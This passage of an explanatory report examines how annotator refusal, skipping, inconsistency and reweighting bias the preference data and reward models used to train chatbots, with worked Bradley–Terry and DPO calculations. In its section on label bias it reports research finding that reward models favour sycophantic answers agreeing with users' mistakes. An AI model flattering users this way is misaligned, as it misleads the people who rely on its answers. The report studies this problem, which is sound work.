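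Barry and colleagues analysed answers that people gave, so their study does not show who refuses to trade. But if opponents of euthanasia tend to give up fewer years, excluding everyone who gives up none will probably remove too many of them. In the assisted-dying job, removing annotators who reject both answers could remove many of the people with moral objections, even if they agreed to take part and stayed to the end.

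### Whether to add "neither" or "I object"

The best argument for adding such an option is that people use it when they have it, and developers can't reconstruct its results from forced choices. Nobody could have told from the forced answers on gender that almost everyone would prefer equal treatment. In the kidney experiment, neither deleting nor splitting the coin flips reproduced the forced result, so a developer who does either is guessing what undecided people meant.

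People's reasons for objecting can also be useful. *Long-term evolution of preferences for conservation projects in the Seto Inland Sea*, a Japanese study, treats the reasons people gave for protesting as information about how to run the projects. A chatbot developer could use objections even more directly. If annotators reject both answers, the developer can write a third, whereas a car in an unavoidable crash has only a few possible moves. On assisted dying, for example, the third answer might explain the religious objections as well as the case for personal choice.

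But people choose an extra option for other reasons too. Many surveys that ask people to choose between environmental policies also let them choose no change. *Choosing not to choose*, a meta-analysis of such surveys, found that the preference for "no change" was weaker when researchers excluded protesters and made the task easier. So some people choose the extra option as a protest, and others probably choose it because comparing the alternatives is hard. A paid annotator in a hurry might click "neither" to get to the next pair.

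Wording also matters, as the results on age show. Fewer people would probably choose "Both answers are unacceptable" than "I would prefer something more balanced". If annotators rejected as many pairs as the kidney participants did, a developer would also lose 30% of the direct comparisons and have to pay for more.

The hardest problem is that an objection does not settle what the system should do. A chatbot must respond somehow to a question about assisted dying, even if only by declining to answer. If a person finds every available response offensive, it helps to know which one they find least bad, and a forced choice provides that information.

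Developers can avoid some of these problems by asking two questions. The first would ask whether either answer is acceptable and, if not, why, with options such as "both share a premise I reject" or "I don't know enough to judge". An optional second question would ask which answer is less bad. Developers could then record an annotator's objection separately from any preference between the answers.

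An "I object" button is worth testing against the ordinary forced format, with annotators randomly assigned to one or the other. The developer could vary the wording of the objection to see how much the results depend on it. The comparison should also count how many people quit, because quitting is the only clear way to object in a forced format, and some of those people might stay if they had the button.

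## Skipped items, "don't know" and "cannot compare"

When an annotator skips a pair of chatbot answers or clicks "don't know", the developer gets a blank, which can mean four different things. For example, four annotators might leave the same pair about assisted dying unanswered. A student has no opinion. A bus driver has a firm opinion but hides it because he thinks the developer would disapprove. A nurse thinks the two answers are equally good. A chaplain can't rank them because each is better in one important respect and she can't say which respect matters more. None of the four is stating a principle, unlike the people who chose "treat equally" in the studies of self-driving cars.

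The bus driver's blank is the most likely to bias the data. If people who share his view skip the pair more often than others do, the recorded choices will underrepresent that view. The student has no preference to record, though he may pick an answer anyway if the format requires one. The nurse and the chaplain have both judged the pair, and a developer could learn from their judgements by recording them separately.

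### Equally good, or impossible to rank

Suppose answer A explains the legal options in full, while answer B covers less of the law but responds better to the user's distress. The chaplain can't rank them. The company then corrects a small mistake in A. She agrees that this improves A, but she still can't rank it against B, because the correction doesn't help her weigh fuller legal information against a better response to distress.

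If A and B had been equally good, anything better than A would also have been better than B. Since she doesn't accept that the corrected A is better than B, the original pair was not a tie. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The nurse, by contrast, would now prefer the corrected A.

Treating the chaplain's blank as a tie therefore records a preference she doesn't have. In the Bradley–Terry model, a tie means the two answers have the same score. If the correction adds 1 point to A, the model predicts people will choose the new version over B 73% of the time. Training would then favour the fuller legal answer because of a trivial edit, although the chaplain never said legal detail matters more than comfort.

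One could reply that she has a ranking but isn't sure what it is. The two answers may then be close in value, and the correction is too small for her to notice its effect. A developer could test this by making larger improvements. If a moderate one is enough for her to choose, she was probably just unsure, but if it takes a huge one, the answers probably differ in ways she can't easily weigh against each other.

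### The 2017 rule

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human judgements of pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. Contractors could pick a clip, mark the two as equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together during fitting. They left pairs that contractors couldn't compare out of the database.

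Deleting the pairs that people couldn't compare probably did little harm in that project. Judging a simulated robot's backflip raises no moral question, and someone who couldn't compare two short clips may just have been unable to see what was happening. Deletion is riskier for answers about assisted dying, where the pairs that people can't compare may be the ones in which their values conflict.

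Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people respond at random 10% of the time, so the model never gives a choice more than a 95% probability, however large the gap between the scores. But this rate is the same for every pair, whereas people are more likely to have no opinion on some subjects than on others.

Researchers still discard such cases. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses simulated annotators and drops a pair without labelling it when neither option is informative. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares answers to legal questions by a fixed rule and discards ties, keeping 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. Neither paper discards human judgements, but a developer who applied the same rules to people's answers would exclude all the nurses and chaplains.

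Keeping non-answers in the data helps only if their labels are specific enough. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) let human annotators mark a tie, but gave them a single label for "both bad" and "cannot judge". A developer can't tell from that label how many people thought both answers were bad and how many couldn't judge.

### Learning from "cannot compare"

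Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, propose treating "cannot compare" as a separate kind of answer. Given two options, a person can prefer the first, prefer the second, call them equal or call them incomparable. According to the paper, people may call options incomparable because the question is unclear or because each option is better in some way that matters to them, and its model is designed for the second case.

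The Bradley–Terry model gives each option one score, while the new model gives it a score for each objective. With two objectives, such as legal information and comfort, let *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ be A's lead over B on each one (negative if A is behind). Each possible response then gets a strength, *h*:

$$h_{A} = \frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2}, \qquad h_{B} = -\frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2}, \qquad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\text{cannot compare}} = \beta + \gamma\,\frac{|\delta_1-\delta_2|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

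The probability of a response is *e* raised to its strength, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four responses. *α* and *β* set how readily a person generally says "equal" and "cannot compare", respectively, and *γ* sets how much more likely conflict between the objectives makes "cannot compare".

The table applies the formula to the nurse's and the chaplain's situations, using the values from the paper's test (*α* = 1, *β* = 0, *γ* = 0.5).

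| A compared with B | Prefer A | Prefer B | Equal | Cannot compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference on either objective | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| The same pair after A improves by 2 on both | 65.7% | 1.2% | 24.2% | 8.9% |
| A is 4 ahead on information and 4 behind on comfort | 4.6% | 4.6% | 12.6% | 78.2% |
| The same pair after A improves by 2 on both | 27.2% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 62.3% |

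The same improvement makes A the most likely choice in the tied pair, but "cannot compare" remains the most likely response to the conflicting pair. If both original pairs were recorded as ties, a Bradley–Terry model would predict the same result for both after the improvement.

As with the Bradley–Terry model, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded responses most probable. But the developer cannot tell from "cannot compare" which option is ahead on which objective. A lead of 4 on information and a deficit of 4 on comfort fits the response exactly as well as the reverse, while the midpoint between these two solutions, where the options are level on both objectives, fits badly. A program that improves the scores step by step can therefore get stuck on a poor solution. Drago and colleagues prove that every model that handles the four responses in the way they require has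 this problem. They give a procedure that finds the best solution for two objectives but leave the problem open for three.

Their only test used a simulated expert and no human judgements. The expert compared routes through a grid of 25 squares, and the researchers fitted the model to 5,000 of its responses in each of ten runs. With two objectives, reaching a corner and staying near the top row, the model recovered both well. When the researchers added a third, avoiding obstacles, the model wrongly included part of the penalty for going near them in the scores for the other two. The theory predicts this, because with three or more objectives, many different sets of scores fit the responses equally well, all with the same total across objectives.

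The simulated expert also followed the formula the researchers were fitting, so the test doesn't show whether people behave that way. Some evidence from psychology and economics supports the general idea. Drago and colleagues cite experiments in which people put off a decision more often when the options conflicted, and in which people allowed to defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose.

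The model has two important gaps for value learning. It uses only the differences between options, so if a man finds two answers equally offensive, it treats them as equal and leaves out his objection to both. McElfresh and colleagues' formula for kidney decisions can represent that objection because it includes a threshold for what is acceptable. The model could also treat hidden opinions as conflicting values if many people clicked "cannot compare" to avoid revealing an unpopular view.

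### Opinions hidden behind "don't know"

*The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (Berinsky, 1999), an analysis of a 1992 US election survey, provides the best evidence of hidden opinions in this area. Interviewers asked whether the federal government should ensure that black and white children attend the same schools. They first asked whether people cared enough about the issue to favour a side, and 35.3% gave no opinion. Among those who gave one, 49.4% supported government action.

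Berinsky suspected that some opponents had stayed silent for fear of seeming racist, including people who opposed the policy for reasons other than racism. To test this, he fitted two linked equations to data on 1,915 people, 1,255 of whom had given an opinion. One predicted whether a person would answer, from traits such as education, political knowledge and how often they discussed politics, and the other predicted which side they would take.

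The survey has no opinions from people who didn't answer, so the method relies on people who answered even though their traits made silence likely. If these respondents support integration more than their other characteristics would predict, the model treats whatever made them willing to answer as correlated with support. The estimated correlation between the unexplained parts of the two equations was strong, at 0.75. After correcting for it, Berinsky estimated support in the whole sample at 35.9%, 13.5 points lower.

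That estimate implies that only about one in ten of the people who gave no answer would have supported the policy. Like other statistical models of selection, the method relies on assumptions about unmeasured traits that can't be checked with the survey data. Berinsky therefore tested it on an election, where the true result was known.

In the 1989 race for mayor of New York, David Dinkins, who was black, ran against Rudolph Giuliani, who was white. In a poll in the final week, 56.4% of the people who named one of the two chose Dinkins, while 14% of all respondents were undecided. Dinkins won with 51.2% of the two-party vote. The model predicted 55.3% for him without the correction and 51.8% with it.

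The match is impressive, but one election can't establish that the method works generally. Some undecided voters may really have been undecided and then chosen Giuliani late. Similarly, on the school question, a person who had never thought about integration might have leaned against federal action if pressed, without having hidden anything. The model estimates which way silent people lean, but it can't distinguish a concealed opinion from a weak one. Either kind of silence could bias a developer's data, though only people with concealed opinions would be likely to say more if they had more privacy.

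Annotators have less reason than those respondents to fear embarrassment, since most work alone at a screen rather than with an interviewer. But they may fear losing work. An annotator who knows about agreement checks like OpenAI's for InstructGPT might skip a joke about immigrants rather than call it harmless. Without a skip button, the same person might give the rating the company seems to want, and there would be no missing answer to investigate.

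### Answers without opinions

The opposite error arises when people with no opinion answer anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is common in preference data, and that developers should check whether a response reflects a preference before combining it with others. Their main check is consistency. If someone rates the same thing very differently on two occasions, at least one rating doesn't reliably reflect what that person thinks.

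PRISM found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had rated near-identical material twice. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Some of these differences may have been reasonable, because the chatbot's answers were not exactly the same in 71 of the 136 pairs. The strictest comparison, with the same prompt, answer and model, left 44 inconsistent pairs.

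The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to having no opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to misreading or confusion, and one to a real but unsettled view. One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

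These categories depend partly on the subject matter. The researchers judged that nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about a greeting, so they attributed inconsistent ratings of greetings to having no opinion. They classed most inconsistent ratings on moral and political subjects as opinions formed on the spot, which the paper says may still carry useful information. The clearest examples of missing opinions therefore concern small talk, which matters little for learning people's values.

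A second test used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Prolific workers each rated 150 requests to a chatbot for harmfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent except for wording. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

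In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers then tested their models only on judgements that one answer was "much better", because people had been less consistent about slight preferences.

A figure like 68% has more than one explanation. Ignoring ties, we would expect it if 36% of the choices reflected fixed opinions and people made the rest by tossing a coin. We would also expect it if every choice reflected a real but mild preference, with an 80% chance each time of picking the favoured answer. Deleting inconsistent choices would remove mostly noise in the first case and real preferences in the second. Repeating each pair more times could help distinguish the two, because people with mild preferences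 would pick the same answer most of the time.

To reduce forced guesses, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, tracking how often people use it, and not penalising them for it. The student could then report having no opinion, but the bus driver could also use this option to hide an opinion.

### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to exclude responses that reflect no opinion or give them less weight. They support this with the result mentioned earlier, that filtering the *PluriHarms* data flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points.

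The effects look smaller in the detailed results. The 13.2-point figure is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall mean by about 6.6 points. To count flipped verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at a time. Using only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

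The researchers' measure of inconsistency for this result is a bigger problem, because it did not involve rating anything twice. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. A low ratio counted as consistent.

But Li and colleagues deliberately included both benign and dangerous requests on the same theme. A counsellor might give a harm rating of 5 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for methods, and make similar distinctions on every other theme. Her ratings would vary as much within a theme as across the whole set, so she would look inconsistent. A man who gives 90 to everything about self-harm because he thinks chatbots should avoid the subject would look consistent. This could help explain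 why "consistent" annotators gave higher harm ratings. Filtering on this measure might favour people who judge by topic over people who judge each request.

Age, gender, education, income and politics barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter probably wouldn't remove many more women than men, or many more conservatives than liberals. But for the same reason, the loss would be non-ignorable, and a developer couldn't correct it by matching the remaining annotators to the census.

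There is separate evidence that some of the disagreement in these data is more than noise. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. These effects were small. Annotators' traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% counting combinations of traits, while prompt content explained 27%. A permissive rating can therefore reflect a person's outlook, but most of the disagreement between people remains unexplained, and some may well be random.

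In pairwise comparisons, keeping random answers is usually less harmful than removing a distinct group. If 70% of people with an opinion prefer answer X to answer Y, and a fifth of all recorded choices are made at random, support for X falls to 66%. The gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66, but X still wins. If 55% of 1,000 people prefer X, and a filter removes 200 people, 160 of whom prefer X, support for X drops to 49% and Y wins.

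Random answers do more harm on a rating scale, where they pull the average towards the middle. Careless people may also favour whichever answer appears on the left, though showing the answers in random order would fix this bias. So there is a good case for removing people who answer at random even when one option is plainly better. The case is much weaker on controversial subjects, where a thoughtful person may see the merits of both sides and change their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may discard useful information, and leave open whether it produces better reward models.

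Developers could check for this before excluding anyone. They could repeat some pairs for every annotator, which Ghafouri and colleagues estimate would add 5% to 10% to the cost, and flag the people who often change their answers. They could then compare the flagged people's choices with everyone else's, using only the pairs on which the flagged people chose the same answer both times. If the choices match, removing the flagged people is unlikely to change the result much. If the flagged people consistently prefer different answers, removing them would remove a point of view along with the noise.

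## What a reward model learns from those who stayed

In the objector example, 55% of adults prefer answer X, the more cautious answer about assisted dying, but only 46.25% of participants do, because most objectors decline to take part. A poll reporting that figure would be off by 8.75 percentage points. A chatbot trained on the same choices can end up much further from the public's view, because training tends to exaggerate whichever preference is more common in the data.

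### From a share of choices to a score gap

Running the Bradley–Terry formula backwards gives the score gap that best fits a recorded share *p* of choices for X:

$$r(X) - r(Y) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The population's 55% gives a gap of +0.20, so X scores slightly higher than Y. The participants' 46.25% gives a gap of −0.15, so Y scores slightly higher than X. Both gaps are small on a scale where a gap of 2 means an 88% preference.

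Taking a majority vote before fitting increases the error. If five people judge a pair, X wins the vote 59% of the time when they come from the whole population, but only 43% when they come from the participants. The bias grows from under 9 percentage points to about 16.

### From a score gap to the chatbot's answers

In the last step of training, a setting called *β* controls the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give the standard formula for the best achievable result:

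$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{q_0(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here *q*₀(*y* | *x*) is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, *q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability after training, and *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims at the same result.

With only two possible answers, the odds of X after training are the starting odds multiplied by *e* to the power of the score gap divided by *β*. Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time and *β* is 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. With the population's gap of +0.20, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, and the chatbot gives X 88% of the time. With the participants' gap of −0.15, it gives X 18% of the time, so an error of 8.75 points in the data leads to an error of 70 points in the chatbot's behaviour.

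A larger *β* means a weaker push away from the starting model and a smaller error.

| *β* | Gives X, trained on the population's preferences | Gives X, trained on the participants' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 43% |
| 1 | 55% | 46% |

Rafailov and colleagues used a value of 0.5 for summarising online posts. At 1, the chatbot reproduces the recorded shares, and at very high values it keeps giving each answer about half the time, whatever people chose.

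The table would show distortion even if everyone took part, because a 55% majority would get 88% of the answers at *β* = 0.1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that with no penalty, a 51% majority would get every answer. They call the near-disappearance of minority preferences *preference collapse*. Refusal matters so much in the objector example because it changes which side is the majority, and training then exaggerates the wrong side's lead.

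Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a reward for variety, so that the chatbot gives each answer as often as the reward model implies people prefer it. In tests on two language models, this brought the models' preferences 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's, by the paper's measure. In the objector example, a perfect version of the method would give X 46.25% of the time, so training would no longer magnify the error, but the error would remain.

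### How far to trust the calculation

The 88% and 18% figures assume, for simplicity, that the reward model fits the recorded share exactly, that the chatbot has only two answers to choose from, and that training reaches the best achievable result. Developers often stop training earlier, which leaves the chatbot closer to where it started. The value of *β* means little without the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving *β*.

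Many pairs in real datasets get only one label, so no reward model could learn a 46.25% share from a single pair. It has to learn from patterns across many similar pairs. If objectors' labels are missing from hundreds of pairs about the end of life, the reward model may learn to score permissive answers higher in general. It could then do the same for an unlabelled question about withdrawing life support.

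The even start is the least realistic assumption when X and Y are two specific pieces of text. Xiao and colleagues found that the starting model usually gave nearly all the probability to one of the two, perhaps because longer answers are much less probable than shorter ones. But X and Y can also stand for two kinds of answer, cautious and permissive, each with many wordings. The starting model need not favour either kind so heavily, and the same formula applies if all wordings of the same kind have the same score.

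The damage is smaller when the starting model already strongly favours one answer. If it gives X 90% of the time, then at *β* = 0.1 training on the population's preferences raises this to 98.5%, while training on the participants' lowers it to 67%. If it starts at 99%, the results are 99.9% and 96%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves more generally that the change in how often a model shows some behaviour is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the starting model shows it, so the change almost vanishes when *p* is close to 0 or 1.

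### More labels from the same people

Shapira and colleagues study a different bias, annotators' preference for answers that agree with a user's false belief, but their analysis also explains why the company can't fix its problem by buying more labels. Even when they assume unlimited data and a reward model that can fit any pattern, the annotators' bias ends up in the scores.

A small dataset is more likely than a large one to give the right order by luck. X would come out ahead about a quarter of the time with 48 participants' choices, but almost never with 4,800.

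Labels that objectors give on other subjects may not help either. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) simulated one group of people who judged answers by how helpful they were and another who judged by how harmless they were. The reward models were given the group each label came from. When each group labelled only its own kind of prompt, three different reward models each correctly predicted slightly under 55% of a group's choices on the other kind, which is not much better than guessing. Accuracy improved as the groups labelled more of each other's prompts.

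The company could face the same problem with objectors who label pairs about spreadsheets and complaint letters but skip every pair about dying. Even if it knew who they were and had thousands of their choices, it might have little basis for predicting how they would label the pairs they skipped.

### Why the usual accuracy test misses the fault

Developers normally check a reward model on labelled pairs held out from its training. Accuracy is the share of these pairs on which the model gives the annotator's chosen answer the higher score. If the same pool of people labelled both the training and test pairs, the test has the same bias as the training data.

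In the objector example, a reward model that favours Y agrees with 53.75% of the participants' test labels, while one that favours X agrees with 46.25%. The developer would therefore pick the model that gets the population's preference wrong. Test labels from a random sample of the public would reverse the ranking, with 55% agreement for the model that favours X and 45% for the model that favours Y. Even then, the difference would be easy to miss in an overall score. If such pairs made up 2% of the test, favouring the wrong answer on all of them would lower total accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

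Another experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shows that a flawed reward model can look better than it is on a test that shares its training data's flaws. They generated preferences with a formula that gave some weight to an answer's truthfulness and more to how well it followed instructions. In one training set, the two qualities almost always went together (a correlation of 0.9), so the data gave little evidence of how much each one mattered. A model trained on this set still predicted 67.6% of choices correctly on new pairs with the same correlation. On pairs where answers that did well on one quality tended to do badly on the other, accuracy fell to 57.8%.

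That experiment studied correlated features of the answers rather than people missing from the data, but its lesson for testing still applies. To find out whether refusal has skewed a reward model, a developer needs some test labels from people outside the usual pool.

### Experiments that corrupt the labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how much label error a reward model can tolerate. The test was prompted by a finding that annotators rarely noticed when an experimenter showed them the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. Wu took Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs, and trained reward models of two sizes on the result, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Wu tested them all on the same 8,552 pairs, with no errors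 added.

The main measure was the reward margin, the average score of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected ones. Wu estimated that swapping the labels in 16.3% of the training pairs would halve the margin in the smaller model, and that it would take 32.6% in the larger one. Accuracy was a much less sensitive measure. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

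The small fall in accuracy hid a larger change in individual rankings. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked about 11% of test pairs in the opposite order from the uncorrupted model. Accuracy fell only slightly because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong while about 5% went from wrong to right. Some of these reversals may reflect only the randomness of training. Still, a developer who cared about a particular subject could not assume from steady accuracy that the model's rankings on that subject had stayed the same.

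Swaps did the most harm on close pairs. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model reversed 40% of its rankings, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest gaps. The assisted-dying pair is also close, with a true gap of only 0.20.

Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the uncorrupted reward model. At 50% corruption, the picks were no better than random ones. Yet every damaged model gave its picks higher scores the more answers it had to choose from, so a company watching only its own reward scores would see steady improvement.

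A sixth to a third of labels had to be wrong before the signal halved, but this does not show that reward models are robust to refusal, because random swaps distort the results less. Swapping 20% of the labels on the assisted-dying pair at random would leave X ahead with 53%, while switching 8.75% of them, all from X to Y, would produce the participants' 46.25%. The experiment also used fairly small models and did not train a chatbot on the damaged rewards.

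Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected the mistake. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement with the mistake became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. So the direction of a reward model's bias predicts how behaviour will change, though the test did not trace the bias to particular annotators.

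### Experiments that change who supplies the labels

Experiments that vary who is in the sample come closer to testing the effect of refusal. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. They then trained models on one group's ratings at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group, and repeated the comparison on seven models.

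Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better on the same measure than those trained on Black participants' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. Differences between groups of annotators can therefore appear in what a trained model writes.

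These comparisons replace one whole group with another, which is a more extreme change than most refusal would cause. If the effect is proportional to a group's share, cutting conservatives from half of the annotators to a quarter would change emotional awareness by about 1.25 points. Everyone in the study had agreed to rate answers for training AI, so conservatives who would refuse such work might differ from those who took part.

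PRISM tests how satisfied people would be if others chose their chatbot. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups from their UK and US samples, let each group pick the model it rated highest out of 21, and measured how well that choice suited various populations. Some groups were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others were made up of 100 people who were all men, all white or all 45 or over.

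Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less, which is ordinary sampling error. Groups drawn from only one kind of person tended to leave everyone else worse off. In the US sample, choices by 100 men served the population less well than choices by 100 people drawn from the full sample.

Groups of 100 white Americans picked models that suited the US sample as a whole better than those picked by mixed groups of 100, but left non-white participants worse off. Perhaps a more uniform group identifies the majority's favourite more reliably. A company that checked only average satisfaction would conclude that leaving out non-white people had improved its product.

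Full participation would not have produced a chatbot that everyone liked best. Even the most popular model in the US sample was the favourite only 45% of the time when people saw it alongside three others. The test involved choosing among finished models, not training on the groups' ratings, so it could not show whether training would magnify the differences.

Wu changed labels, and the other two experiments changed the demographic mix of people, but none of the three varied refusal itself. To test refusal directly, researchers would invite a random sample, record who refused, obtain those people's preferences some other way, and train one model with those preferences and one without.

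### Annotators who stay but change

The people who stay may also judge differently as the work goes on. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They have no data showing this happens. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and their numbers are illustrative.

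Suppose strain affects the annotators behind 20% of the labels and makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. A pair that would have split evenly then splits 53% to 47%, which produces a score gap of 0.12. At *β* = 0.1, a chatbot that started out equally likely to give either answer would give the comforting one 77% of the time. The formulas are the same as in the objector example, so the mechanism is plausible if the shift in preferences exists.

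Dropout could hide the effects of strain or add a bias of its own. If the most distressed annotators leave, the remaining labels may shift less than Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect. If poorer workers can't afford to leave, the labels may reflect both strain and the loss of people with other options. A change in the average label over time would not distinguish these cases, so a developer would need to compare each annotator's early and late choices.

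### When missing people make little difference

Refusal does little harm when refusers and participants agree about which answer in a pair is better. It can also bias the recorded share without changing behaviour much, as long as the same answer stays well ahead. The table shows three questions from the earlier example, with *β* = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities for both answers.

| The two answers concern | Population preferring X | Participants preferring X | Gives X, trained on the population's preferences | Gives X, trained on the participants' preferences |
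|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted dying | 55% | 46.25% | 88% | 18% |
| Embryo research | 31% | 36.25% | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| The tone of a complaint letter | 41.5% | 40.6% | 3.1% | 2.2% |

The embryo question has a bias of more than 5 points, but the chatbot almost always gives Y whether or not everybody takes part. With weaker training, at *β* = 1, the bias would be visible because the chatbot would give X 36% of the time instead of 31%. Strong training therefore magnifies bias on closely divided questions and hides it on lopsided ones. The hidden bias is harmless only in the narrow sense that it barely changes the chatbot's answers, since the 31% who prefer X almost never get it even when everybody takes part.

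When two responses differ plainly in quality, such as a right and a wrong answer to a sum, a large majority of annotators usually prefers the same one. PRISM supports this indirectly. Its participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100, but were much more divided about whether a chatbot should reflect their values. People who refused to take part might agree less, but probably few of them would prefer wrong answers to sums. For programming and mathematics, developers can often replace human judgement with software tests or proof checkers, so there are no annotators whose refusal could skew the results.

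Refusal to label also matters less when later training relies on written principles, because the participating labelers' choices have less influence. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods, because training on explicit rules can avoid copying annotators' biases. Ali and colleagues warn that principles fixed in advance may impose a narrow set of values. A model that applies the rules may also have been trained on human preference data, and could then carry the bias in that data into how it interprets a vague rule such as "respect the user's choices".

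Written principles also depend on who writes them. If a company's staff write them, the public's willingness to label data matters little, but the public has no direct say in the principles either. If the public helps write them, as in *Collective Constitutional AI*, refusal to take part can skew the principles.

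## Reweighting the people who answered

If too few objectors take part, the company can give more weight to the choices of those who do. Pollsters routinely correct surveys this way, weighting respondents so that the sample matches the population on chosen characteristics. The company needs no new annotators for this, but it must know which characteristics matter and how common they are in the population.

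### Calculating the weights

Post-stratification sorts people into groups and weights each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Objectors are 30% of adults but only 12.5% of participants, so each objector gets a weight of 0.30 ÷ 0.125 = 2.4. The others are 70% of adults and 87.5% of participants, so each of them gets a weight of 0.8. Among the 480 participants, 54 objectors and 168 others prefer X. After weighting, they count as 54 × 2.4 + 168 × 0.8 = 264 people, or 55% of 480, which matches the true figure.

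Inverse-probability weighting gives the same result using each person's probability of taking part. Objectors have a 20% chance of taking part, so each one who does represents five objectors and gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The others have a 60% chance, so their weight is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. The ratio of the weights is still three to one, so support for X is still 55%. This method works better with many characteristics, because a statistical model can estimate each person's probability from all of them at once. However, a company that knows nothing about the people who declined has to estimate the probabilities by comparing its participants with an outside sample of the population.

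Weighting makes results less precise because they depend more on fewer people. A standard approximation of the equivalent unweighted sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 annotators, of whom 125 are objectors, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 1,280, which gives about 781. (Unlike Meng's effective sample size, this figure accounts only for random error, not bias.) The margin of error grows from 3.1 to 3.5 percentage points, a small increase compared with the 8.75-point bias that weighting removes.

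Weighting by the wrong characteristic corrects much less of the skew. Weighting by age changes nothing if objectors are equally common and equally reluctant to take part at every age, and it helps little even if objecting is clearly linked to age. Suppose 40% of the older half of the population object and 20% of the younger half. Weighting participants to match the census on age then raises measured support for X to only 46.5%, because within each age group objectors are still a third as likely as others to take part.

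### Weights in the reward model's loss

To fit a reward model, the developer minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model gives low probabilities to the choices people made. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), the loss for one choice is the negative logarithm of its Bradley–Terry probability. A weighted loss multiplies each of these terms by a weight:

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \ln P(\text{chosen}_i \succ \text{rejected}_i \mid x_i)$$

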